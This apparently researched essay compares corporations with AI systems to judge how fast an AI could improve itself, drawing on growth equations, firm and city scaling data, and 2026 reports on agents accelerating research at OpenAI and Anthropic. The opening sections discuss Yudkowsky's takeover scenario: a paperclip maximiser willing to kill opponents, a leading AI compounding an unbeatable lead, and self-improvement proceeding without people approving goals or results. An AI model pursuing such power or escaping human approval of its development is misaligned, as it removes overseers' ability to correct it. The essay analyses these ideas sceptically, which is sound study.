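Yudkowsky also expects an AI to benefit from being one large mind. A firm with a hard problem can hire more people but cannot give anyone a bigger brain, and its employees have to share their thoughts through speech and writing. An AI system can pass a large amount of information directly from one part of its network to another. Developers have repeatedly made models more capable by training larger networks, so this difference is at least partly real.

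Another established difference is that developers run many copies of the same model, and each copy starts with everything the original knows, whereas a firm has to recruit and train every new engineer. Yudkowsky also predicts that the copies will cooperate perfectly, but copies do not cooperate merely because they are identical. At the Wuzhen event, two human players each partnered with a copy of AlphaGo, so the copies played against each other. Copies will cooperate if they have the same goal, which depends on their training and on the instructions each one gets.

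Yudkowsky points out that a corporation's thinking happens almost entirely in human brains, which the corporation cannot redesign. When companies try to improve how they think, he says, they often end up with more bureaucracy. AI systems can so far only partly rewrite their own algorithms. They already write code and run experiments for the companies developing their successors, but a system that keeps making itself more capable, without people choosing the goals or approving the results, remains a prediction.

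Yudkowsky imagines that the second-best AI project is two months behind the best. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people could do about 167 years of thinking in that time. The leader might use it to compound its lead until the second project can never catch up. Whether this happens depends on what limits progress. If the next improvement requires a training run that takes both projects three months, the leader will spend most of its 167 years waiting, and its rival will still be two months behind.

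Yudkowsky also suggests that a very intelligent AI could make up for starting with few resources, for example by solving protein folding, the problem of how a protein takes its shape, and then designing its own organisms. DeepMind's program AlphaFold has since become very good at predicting the shapes of proteins. This has helped biologists a great deal, but it has not given anyone power over the rest of the world. It shows that a scientific breakthrough is a long way from the kind of advantage Yudkowsky describes, though AlphaFold has no aims and so does not test what he feared.

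The last difference on his list is motive, since a paperclip maximiser would actually want to kill everyone who stood in its way. That follows from the definition of a paperclip maximiser, but comparing abilities can't show whether real AI systems will have such goals.

### AI only somewhat above human level

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined extreme, and almost anything real looks weak compared with it. AI systems will not necessarily go straight from human ability to that extreme. Genewein and colleagues' definitions leave a wide range between human-level AI and superintelligence.

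Miles's model roughly compares firms with AI systems in that range, and it implies that a large workforce can make up for a small difference in ability but not a big one. Suppose an AI's ideas have the same spread in quality as a person's but an average of 110 instead of 100. If 100 copies each produce an independent idea, the best will be worth about 160 on average. A firm would need about 450 people to match this, a number an ordinary company could easily employ. If the AI's average is 150, the best of 100 ideas will be worth about 200, and the firm would need about two million people.

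Even these figures probably overstate how well the AI would do, because copies of one program are likely to think alike. If the correlation between the copies' ideas is 0.9, the best of 100 ideas from the slightly superhuman AI will be worth only about 126. A hundred people whose ideas have a correlation of 0.5 would do better, with an expected best of 135. These numbers only illustrate how a varied group of people could have better ideas than many copies of a somewhat cleverer machine, since nobody has measured the correlations for people and AI systems working on business strategy.

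Speed and copying would matter even if an AI were no better than a good engineer. If it worked ten times faster, it could do ten years of an engineer's thinking in one year. Its owners could also put a thousand copies to work immediately, if they had enough computers. No firm made of people can do either, so the record of such firms is a poor guide to how quickly an AI like this could react or expand its workforce.

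Most of the differences from a corporation that make Yudkowsky's maximiser frightening require ability far beyond that of people. An AI slightly cleverer than people could not count on finding plans that nobody else could understand, or on overpowering opponents who had far more money and equipment. Like a corporation, it would need suppliers and allies and would have to take account of the law. We can therefore learn more from the history of corporations about the first AI systems to pass human level than about later ones.

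Miles assumed that corporations do not use AI, because the comparison would otherwise become circular. That simplification matters more now than it did in 2018. Today, a company that had to play Go would run a Go program and beat every human champion. Likewise, a somewhat superhuman AI would be dealing with companies and governments that had their own AI systems. Even if it could outthink their employees, it might not outthink the organizations as a whole.

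## How far firms can improve themselves

A firm can buy better machines, replace its staff, rewrite its procedures and reorganise its departments. It can train its employees, but it can't change how their brains work. It can try to hire cleverer people, but their number is limited and other firms want them too. How far a firm can improve itself therefore depends on how much it can gain from other changes, such as better machines and procedures, and on whether each gain makes the next one easier.

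### Better designs, more knowledge and division of labour

Genewein and colleagues describe three ways in which AI systems could improve themselves, and compare each with a process that made humans more capable.

One way a firm or an AI system could improve itself is to change the design of the mind that does its thinking. A firm that relies on human brains can hardly do this, because human genes change slowly, over many generations. An AI system's design includes its code, its training method and the chips it runs on, and people or other AI systems can change these much faster.

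Another way to improve is to accumulate knowledge. People use books and tools to avoid repeating others' work. AI systems can store notes, or developers can train the next model on what the last one produced. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, improved this way with no change to its underlying design. Firms accumulate knowledge in manuals, drawings and software, but employees have to read the manuals, and experienced engineers never write down everything they know.

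Groups can also divide their labour. Specialists waste less effort, and the group can use what it saves to support more specialists. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, even with access to every scientific text. Firms are very good at dividing labour. Groups of AI agents are currently less good at it, because they often consist of one general-purpose model with different instructions. Most of their gains come from working in parallel.

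Genewein and colleagues think that better designs could play a much larger role for AI than they did in human history. They also expect obstacles. Experiments may have to keep getting larger, new chips need factories, and self-improvement could stall if nobody can tell quickly and reliably whether a change is for the better, which is a problem for firms too.

### The reinvestment equation

A simple equation describes an entity that uses its ability to increase its ability:

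d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r*

Here *A* is ability, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it grows, and *k* sets the pace at the start. The exponent *r* is how strongly greater ability speeds up further improvement. Suppose ability starts at 1 and *k* is 0.1 per year, so ability initially grows by 10% a year whatever the value of *r*.

| | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the first doubling | 8.3 years | 6.9 years | 5.9 years |
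| Time for the second doubling | 11.7 years | 6.9 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for the third doubling | 16.6 years | 6.9 years | 2.9 years |
| Ability after 10 years | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| Ability after 19 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |

When *r* is below 1, ability keeps growing but each doubling takes longer than the last. Growth is exponential when *r* is 1 and hyperbolic when *r* is above 1. If *r* is 1.5, ability in the equation becomes infinite after 20 years, so in reality *r* would have to fall before then.

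*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls a temporary acceleration of this kind a "growth spurt". For example, if software already runs at half the speed its chip allows, programmers can double its speed only once.

The value of *r* depends on who does the research. Economists often assume that progress depends on research effort, *R*, as well as on what people have already achieved:

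d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *R*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If the research staff never grows, *r* is 1 − β, which is below 1 whenever ideas are getting harder to find. But if AI systems do the research, and research effort rises in proportion to their ability, *r* becomes 1 − β + λ, which is above 1 if λ is greater than β. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses the ratio λ/β as a measure of the returns to research.

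Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5. A firm with a fixed human staff then has an *r* of 0.5, and its progress slows. A firm whose product does all its research has an *r* of 1.3, and its progress accelerates, even though ideas get harder to find at the same rate for both. So even perfect data on how human-staffed firms improve would not show what an automated firm could do.

An ordinary firm can use its profits to hire more researchers, but firms as a whole soon run short of people because money cannot produce trained adults on demand. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) shows that growth becomes hyperbolic if producers can use their output to buy more of every input and doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. Labour has always been the input they could not buy in unlimited amounts, but AI might change that.

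### Yudkowsky's question about returns

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reply that this does not follow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to turn this into a question that evidence could answer. He asked about the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much better a mind becomes when it uses its thinking to build a better mind. He proposed that each side write down the curve it believed in and say which historical facts would refute it. In the equation, people who expect an explosion believe *r* will be above 1 for AI over a wide range of ability, and people who expect progress to fizzle out believe it will be below 1.

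Part of his evidence came from human evolution. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years. Natural selection does not get better at improving brains over time, so if steady selection produced steady gains, the returns on improving a brain cannot have diminished very steeply. But selection may not have been steady, since language and tools probably made a clever brain more useful.

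He also considered chess programs, whose ratings have tended to rise by a roughly constant number of points with each doubling of computing speed. A sceptic can say that programs need exponentially more computing power to make steady progress. An optimist can reply that computing power was growing exponentially anyway, and that the steady rise took programs from beginner to far above the world champion. Much of the disagreement about *r* is about how to measure ability.

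In 2012 Sebastian Benthall argued that organisations might already be undergoing an intelligence explosion, but he was more sceptical in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017). The paper examines Bostrom's formula, in which the rate of improvement is the effort put into improving a system divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, growth is exponential. Benthall pointed out that recalcitrance might rise in proportion to intelligence too, in which case the two would cancel out and intelligence would increase by the same amount every year. This would make *r* zero in the reinvestment equation, so ability in the example above would only have doubled after ten years. Benthall did not consider this argument decisive, because nobody knows how recalcitrance behaves.

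### Why research gets harder

The best-known evidence on β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They measured research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it, and found that it was falling sharply almost everywhere. The number of transistors on a chip had kept doubling about every two years, but by the mid-2010s each doubling needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

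They also compared individual American companies' research spending with growth in sales, employment and other measures of success from decade to decade. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of these companies, by an average of about 10% a year. At that rate, a company has to double its research effort about every seven years to keep growing at the same pace. Sales growth is a rough measure of new ideas, though, because a company may do good research and still lose customers to a rival whose research is better.

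The figures show that *r* is below 1 when the number of researchers stays the same, but the figures for chips suggest that AI could still improve itself explosively. Cunningham and colleagues show that, when growth is steady, λ/β equals the technology's growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Chip density doubled every two years while research effort doubled about every ten, so λ/β for chips is about 5, far above the threshold of 1.

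If research effort had risen in proportion to chip density, progress would have accelerated. Research effort did not keep pace because denser chips do not replace engineers or the factories and equipment they need to test a new design.

### What happened in the Indian textile mills

Many firms could gain a lot without inventing new methods, by adopting ones that others already use. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013), in *Does Management Matter?*, tested this with a randomised trial in 17 textile firms near Mumbai. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at every plant in the trial, then stayed another four months at randomly chosen treatment plants to help carry out their recommendations. These were mostly simple, such as recording defects, tracking yarn stock and holding daily production meetings.

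Innovation Growth Lab, which collects trials of business policies, reports that defects fell by about a third, inventory fell by a sixth and output rose by 9.4%. Productivity rose by about 17% in the first year, and annual profits by about $325,000 per plant. The consulting would have cost about $250,000 at market prices, so it would have paid for itself within a year. These estimates are imprecise because the trial included only 17 firms, and in a 2011 working paper the researchers had estimated the productivity gain at 11%.

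J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* tentatively suggests that owners had not made these profitable changes years earlier mainly because they lacked information. Owners had often never heard of daily factory meetings or standard operating procedures. They knew that other firms measured defects, but did not believe that doing so would raise their own profits. Advice alone was not enough, since the plants that received only the diagnosis typically didn't adopt the more complex practices.

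In 2020 Bloom, Aprajit Mahajan, David McKenzie and John Roberts published *Do Management Interventions Last?*, a follow-up for which they returned to the firms nine years after the experiment. The treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but still used far more of them than the other plants did. Many practices had spread to other plants within the same firm, but few to other firms. Owners and managers often said practices were lost because a key manager had left or directors had too little time.

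Outsiders brought the improvements in this trial, so it does not show what firms can do by themselves. But if better management had made these firms much better at finding further improvements, the treated plants should have kept adding new practices, and instead they lost many of the ones they already had.

Good practices can also spread slowly within a company. In a 1996 study, *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, the management researcher Gabriel Szulanski examined 122 attempts at eight companies to transfer a practice from one part of the company to another. The largest barriers were gaps in knowledge, rather than the resentment and lack of motivation he had expected to matter. The recipients often lacked the background to use the practice, and nobody was sure exactly why it had worked.

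AI has spread through ordinary firms in much the same way. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

### Penrose's limit

The economist Edith Penrose explained in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) why even a well-run firm with plenty of money cannot expand as fast as it likes. New managers have to learn how the firm works and how to work with their colleagues, and they can only learn this from people already there. If a firm hires too many managers at once, it will be run by people who do not know it. Training newcomers also leaves existing managers less time to run the business or plan its expansion.

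If each manager can properly train one other person every five years, the number of capable managers can double every five years, which is growth of about 15% a year. More money will not raise this limit unless it helps managers train people faster. The firm can still grow to any size eventually, because the newcomers go on to train others. Penrose's limit therefore restricts *k* in the reinvestment equation but does not push *r* below 1.

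The Indian trial suggests that limits on managers' time can also protect badly run firms from competition. Bloom and colleagues found that the better-run mills could not expand easily enough to drive the badly run ones out of business.

### Whether firms seek better judgement

A firm might improve its decisions without changing anyone's brain by making better use of what its employees already know. One method is an internal prediction market, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will launch on time. The price of a bet gives an estimate of how likely the event is.

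In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), the economists Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied prediction markets at Google, Ford and a large materials company. The markets had few traders and small prizes, but their forecasts were more accurate than those of the companies' experts, reducing the average squared error by as much as 25%. Very few companies use prediction markets despite these results.

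Hanson, who has promoted prediction markets for decades, thinks managers often dislike them for political reasons. A public forecast that a project will be late embarrasses whoever promised to finish it on time. If he is right, some firms reject a way to improve their judgement because it threatens the people in charge.

But this is a small test. A 25% reduction in squared error reduces the typical error by only about 13%, and a better sales forecast may not change any decision. Firms have also adopted many other aids to judgement, such as accounting, quality control and statistical forecasting. Still, the example shows that firms don't always adopt improvements that work.

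### Laboratories whose product does research

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are an exception to much of this. Their AI models do part of the thinking that goes into the next models, so these companies can improve some of the intelligence they rely on. They can also give a better model to every researcher at once, without waiting for a practice to spread from plant to plant.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from AI agents for every day of human work. People still did nearly all the high-level planning. They also had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

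In November, OpenAI published new figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

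Some of this improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to give the agents. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that the agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes.

Most of the important ideas still come from people. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, researchers credited people with every main idea in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that one researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea but could not get it to work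 well until Codex suggested a change.

### How much faster the research goes

The success rate on individual tasks does not measure how much faster research is going overall. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's staff. If the smaller team with agents would be as productive as the full team without them, each person with agents does the work of about 1.7 people. The question was hypothetical, though.

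Anthropic employees gave much higher figures. Those who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* There are good reasons to doubt such answers. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people find it hard to estimate accurately how much AI raises their productivity. Counting lines of code is not much more reliable. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines per day, but said this almost certainly overstated the real gain.

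METR later spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research, with access to internal data. It found that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration, and thought AI was responsible for most of it.

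Outsiders cannot fully check this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said publishing it might help other companies go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as agreeing that AI is speeding up the research, but saying "it's hard to say exactly how much".

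A twelvefold gain for individuals could produce only a twofold gain for the company. Suppose AI makes people 12 times faster at work that used to take 55% of a research project's time, and no faster at the rest. The whole project would then go about twice as fast.

OpenAI's own progress shows a smaller change. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) says OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on a general index of AI ability. Epoch AI, which created the index, puts the trend for the best models since September 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher, but the comparison is rough because the two figures cover different models and periods.

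Naam, who had used Intel as an example of a feedback loop that did not run away, remains sceptical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that OpenAI's agents are progressing to longer tasks much more slowly than influential forecasts predicted. He looks at tasks the agents complete 80% of the time, a reasonable standard for work that nobody will check closely.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

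Research can speed up even if *r* is not above 1, because the companies are also adding staff and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether progress would keep accelerating if those inputs stopped growing.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled every year. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each doubling of efficiency would then have to at least double research effort. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on Epoch's index, so each point would have to make research about 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports since coding agents arrived, they put the actual gain at about 9% per point. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency raises research effort by only about half.

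They published this estimate in September 2026, before METR's report on Anthropic, and added that the gain per point had recently been increasing. They also had almost no data on how much the companies spend running their own agents. OpenAI had said in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

Limited computing power could still slow the loop, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu model this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. If the elasticity is 0.5 and the two start out equally important, ten times as much thinking raises research effort by only 82%, and unlimited thinking could at most double it. If the elasticity is 1, the same tenfold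 increase more than triples research effort, and there is no upper limit. Their attempt to estimate the actual elasticity from company data was inconclusive.

Choosing better experiments could get more out of the same computers. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well AI systems make these choices, a skill it calls "research taste". Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 9% per point left out research taste. *TasteVal* includes it and finds that, under some plausible assumptions, a fully automated laboratory could sustain its own progress. But the test uses small experiments that run on a single chip and give quick, clear results, while the largest companies have to choose between far bigger and more expensive ones.

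OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than their agents at choosing what to work on. One of them told the company that he had no confidence this would last.

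## How fast firms and cities grow

If firms improved themselves at an accelerating rate, with *r* above 1 in the reinvestment equation, the largest ones should grow fastest in percentage terms. With an *r* of 1.5, a firm 100 times the size of another would have ten times its percentage growth rate. Size is only a rough stand-in for ability, but it is much easier to measure, and economists have been comparing the growth of large and small firms for almost a century.

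### Gibrat's law

In 1931 the French economist Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's percentage growth does not depend on its size. If a firm has size *S* this year, its size next year is

*S* × (1 + ε)

where ε is a random number that follows the same distribution for a corner shop and a steelmaker. Gibrat also assumed that one year's growth has no connection with the next year's, and that firms do not affect each other. Average growth under these rules is exponential, with *r* equal to 1. Luck alone then produces a few giants, because each good year multiplies the gains from earlier ones. The existence of giant firms therefore doesn't show that size helps them to grow.

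*Scaling behavior in economics*, by Amaral, Buldyrev and colleagues, found no significant relationship between size and average growth among all publicly traded American manufacturers between 1974 and 1993. One earlier study, which measured firms by their assets, found that growth rose slightly with size, while two that counted employees found that it fell slightly. None of these results suggests that getting bigger makes a firm grow much faster.

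Gibrat's other predictions were less accurate. If random growth simply accumulated, firm sizes should have spread further apart over the 20 years, but their distribution hardly changed, probably in part because new companies kept arriving and old ones kept leaving.

Large firms also grow more steadily than small ones. In 1996 Michael Stanley and others from the same team reported in *Nature* that the spread of growth rates (their standard deviation) falls roughly in proportion to *S*^−0.2, where *S* is a firm's sales. A firm with 1,000 times the sales of another therefore has about a quarter of the spread. If the larger firm consisted of 1,000 independent businesses, their good and bad years would mostly cancel out, leaving about a thirtieth of the spread. The results of real divisions cancel out less because they share managers and customers, and a recession hits them all at once. According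 to *The Size Variance Relationship of Business Firm Growth Rates* (2009), no single exponent fits firms of all sizes, because the effect is absent in the smallest firms and slowly strengthens with size. *Statistical models for company growth* notes that the pattern extends to countries, if one treats them as very large companies.

This steadiness makes it hard for a large firm to outgrow the economy by luck. Amaral and colleagues found that firms' growth rates follow a tent-shaped curve, which has more extreme years than a bell curve. If average growth is zero and the spread is 40% among small firms and 10% among firms 1,000 times larger, this curve implies that about one small firm in 23 doubles in a given year, compared with one large firm in 36,000.

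### The largest firms and the oldest

The database behind these studies leaves out privately owned firms. In *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed*, Axtell (2001) used census data on about 5.5 million American firms in 1997. He found that the number of firms above a given size is inversely proportional to that size, a pattern known as a Zipf distribution. For example, firms with at least 1,000 employees are about a tenth as common as firms with at least 100. He found nearly the same pattern when he measured firms by revenue and when he used data from 1992.

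In Axtell's figures for 1997, 842 firms had at least 9,842 employees. By this rule, about ten of them should have had at least 797,162, or 81 times as many, but none did, so the largest firm employed less than 1% of the American workforce. If size had given the biggest firms an accelerating advantage, some should have been far larger than the rule predicts. Evidently none was, though figures for a single year cannot show how each firm reached its size.

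If a firm's share of the economy grew by 10% a year, it would take about 72 years to become 1,000 times larger. Few firms last that long. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) studied more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. About half disappeared within about ten years, and a company's risk of disappearing in any year hardly depended on its age. At that rate, fewer than one in 100 would last 72 years.

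Companies often disappear without failing, though. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of the cases, while bankruptcy and liquidation together accounted for 8%. A takeover ends one company but adds its staff and customers to another, so the combined business may go on growing. Lifespans also vary widely. *On the Mortality of Companies* lists 53 firms that belonged to Britain's FTSE 100 share index in 1984 but not in 2021, with lifespans ranging from 13 years for an oil company to 259 years for a brewery.

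Daepp and colleagues found that a company's risk of dying hardly falls with age, which suggests that companies don't steadily get better at surviving. But the researchers counted a company's age from the year it first reported sales in a database of public companies, when it might already have survived for decades. *Zipf's law and maximum sustainable growth* (2010) cites earlier research in which older firms failed less often.

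### Why cities might grow ever faster

Cities usually outlast firms, and some physicists think they also benefit more from size. In 2007 Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and others proposed a formula for how a city's characteristics depend on its population, using data from the United States, Germany and China. As *A synergetic perspective on urban scaling, urban regulatory focus and their interrelations* sets it out, the formula is

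*Y* = *Y*₀ × *N*^β

where *Y* is the quantity of interest, *N* is the population and *Y*₀ is a constant that can change over time. For road surface, β is below 1, because people in a large city share roads. For household electricity use it is about 1. For incomes and patents, which depend on people dealing with each other, it is above 1.

For economic output, β is about 1.15, so doubling a city's population multiplies its output by 2^1.15, or about 2.2, which is 11% more per person. (*Universities Scale Like Cities* gives the gain as about 15%, a common approximation.) The usual explanation is that people in larger cities have more contacts and can specialise more. The same contacts spread disease, and *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* adds that crime rises more than proportionally and that people in larger cities walk faster. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2010) concluded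 in *Urban Scaling and Its Deviations* that figures per person are misleading for comparing cities, because they mix the general effect of size with what is special about each place.

The 2007 researchers turned this comparison into a theory of growth. They assumed that a city uses part of its output to maintain the people it has and the rest to add more. If maintaining a person costs *R* a year and adding one costs *E*, then

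d*N*/d*t* = (*Y*₀ × *N*^β − *R* × *N*) / *E*

When β is below 1, maintenance eventually uses all of the city's output, and the population levels off. When β is 1, growth is exponential. When β is above 1 and the city starts with a surplus, the surplus per person keeps rising, so growth is hyperbolic and the population in the equation becomes infinite at a finite date.

No real city can do that, because it would run out of resources first. Bettencourt, West and their colleagues concluded that growth must stall or collapse unless a major innovation changes the conditions and starts a new cycle. Since each cycle starts with a larger city, the innovations have to come closer and closer together. Hanson's estimates in Overcoming Bias' *A City Is A Village Of Villages* loosely fit this idea of renewal, with typical communities growing from about thirty people among foragers to a thousand among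 farmers and a million in industrial societies.

With an exponent of 1.15, however, growth accelerates only slightly. If a city starts out growing by 2% a year and maintenance uses no resources, its population would take 33 years to double the first time, 30 the second and 27 the third. It would become infinite after 333 years. If a new cycle began with a city ten times as large and nothing else had changed, reaching that point would take only 29% less time.

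The theory also assumes that a city turns its surplus into more residents. But rich cities spend much of it on higher living standards, and Greater Tokyo has almost stopped growing despite having more than 35 million people.

### Companies and groups of AI agents

West argued in his 2017 book *Scale* that companies are more like animals than cities. In his view, their sales and profits rise less than proportionally with size, partly because bureaucracy crowds out innovation, so their growth slows and then stops, and eventually they die.

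This seems to conflict with Gibrat's law, but a gentle slowdown would be hard to see in such noisy data. If a firm's growth were proportional to its size to the power 0.9, for example, a firm that grew by 5% a year would still grow by about 3% a year at 100 times the size. Neither Gibrat's law nor West's view gives reason to expect a firm's growth to speed up as it gets larger.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same kind of formula to small groups of AI agents, in which a chief executive agent could hire up to eight specialists. The amount of code a group wrote grew as the number of specialists to the power 0.41, so eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much as one. The exponent was 0.66 on open-ended tasks and 0.31 on tasks with a fixed specification, which leave little extra work for more agents to do.

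These groups look more like West's companies than like cities, but the evidence is thin. Lines of code are a poor measure of value. Zarov and colleagues also calculated that even perfectly proportional output would have produced an exponent of about 0.73, because the chief executive writes code but does not count as a specialist.

### Whether the exponent for cities is real

The prediction of ever faster growth depends on β being above 1, so a small error in estimating β could overturn it. The estimate depends on where researchers decide each city ends.

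Suppose a city of ten million people produces exactly ten times as much as a city of one million, so the true exponent is 1. If the larger city's official boundary leaves out two million of those people, who live in the suburbs but work in the centre, the city appears to produce ten times as much with only eight times as many people. The apparent exponent is then 1.11, most of the way from 1 to 1.15.

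*Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* (2013) tested this by building cities out of small areas in many different ways. Most quantities were proportional to population wherever the boundaries were drawn. For the rest, the exponent varied considerably with the boundaries. According to *The statistical physics of Cities* (2019), some quantities rise more than proportionally with population under one definition of a city and less than proportionally under another. *Urban Scaling Laws* (2024) gives an example in which larger cities look greener than small ones under one official definition, but not under another.

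Defenders of the law reply that some boundaries are better than others. *The hypothesis of urban scaling* (2013) defines a city as a network of people who live near each other and interact strongly, and shows that using parts of cities, or several cities joined together, can bias the exponent. This is a fair reply to the example of the missing commuters. But it is hard to measure who interacts with whom, so researchers usually have to use official areas, such as those based on commuting.

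The results also depend on the statistical method. A simple fit gives every city the same weight, so hundreds of small towns can outweigh New York. It also treats cities as independent, although neighbouring cities trade and share workers. *The benefits and costs of agglomeration* (2024) adds that the standard estimates do not deal with reverse causation. Productive cities attract people, so cities may have grown large because they were already rich. In that case, adding people to a city would raise its output by less than the formula predicts.

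### Doubling times for AI

Anthropic has grown far faster than any of these models of firms predict. Its revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports $16.96 billion for the same quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the quarter before. On the tent-shaped curve with a spread of 10%, a large firm's chance of growing twelvefold in a year is far below one in a trillion. Extreme growth rates are somewhat more common among real firms than on the curve, but manufacturers from the 1970s and 1980s are evidently a poor guide to this company's growth.

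Converting growth figures to doubling times makes it easier to compare figures that cover periods of different lengths. A quantity that grows by a factor *g* in *m* months doubles every *m* × ln 2 / ln *g* months if its growth rate stays constant.

| Quantity | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's quarterly revenue, over the year to the third quarter of 2026 | 12.1 times | 3.3 months |
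| The same, from the first to the second quarter of 2026 | 2.4 times | 2.3 months |
| The same, from the second to the third quarter of 2026 | 1.5 times | 5.4 months |
| Anthropic's staff, over the year to September 2026 | 2.7 times | 8.4 months |
| Length of tasks that AI can complete | 10 times a year | 3.6 months |

Anthropic's revenue growth has already slowed. Even at the latest and slowest of these rates, its annual revenue would equal current world output, roughly $120 trillion, in about five years. Its growth will therefore have to slow much more, unless the world economy also starts growing much faster.

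The last row comes from METR, which measures an AI model by its "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), who introduced the measure, found that the best models had a time horizon of about 50 minutes and that this had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours.

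Revenue and time horizon have been doubling at almost the same pace, but this is a coincidence. Revenue depends on prices and customers as well as a model's abilities. A small improvement can bring in a lot of money if it makes a model just reliable enough for a common job, while a price cut can reduce revenue even as people use the model more. Headcount measures a company's inputs, and a company might hire more people because its research has become harder.

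Ability has no natural unit, so its growth rate depends on the scale used to measure it. Naam reports that among the models METR tested, a gain of about five points on Epoch's index went with a doubling of the time horizon at 80% reliability. The best models have been gaining about 14 points a year. The same progress is therefore linear on Epoch's index but exponential in time horizon, with a doubling time of a little over four months. On a third scale, the share of tasks completed, growth cannot continue for long. OpenAI's agents already complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, and that share can double only once more before it reaches 100%.

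Time horizons also depend on the choice of tasks, as METR (2026) acknowledged in a January update. It had then timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the others. Most of the tasks have answers that are easy to check, and models do less well where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful.

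Work inside AI companies is messier than a test. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while projections from METR's tests are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of the gap arises because specialists who know a project finish tasks faster than the skilled outsiders METR used. The tests may still be right about the direction of progress, but a task horizon of 27 hours does not mean that a company can leave a model unsupervised for that long.

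### What slowed firms, and whether it would slow software

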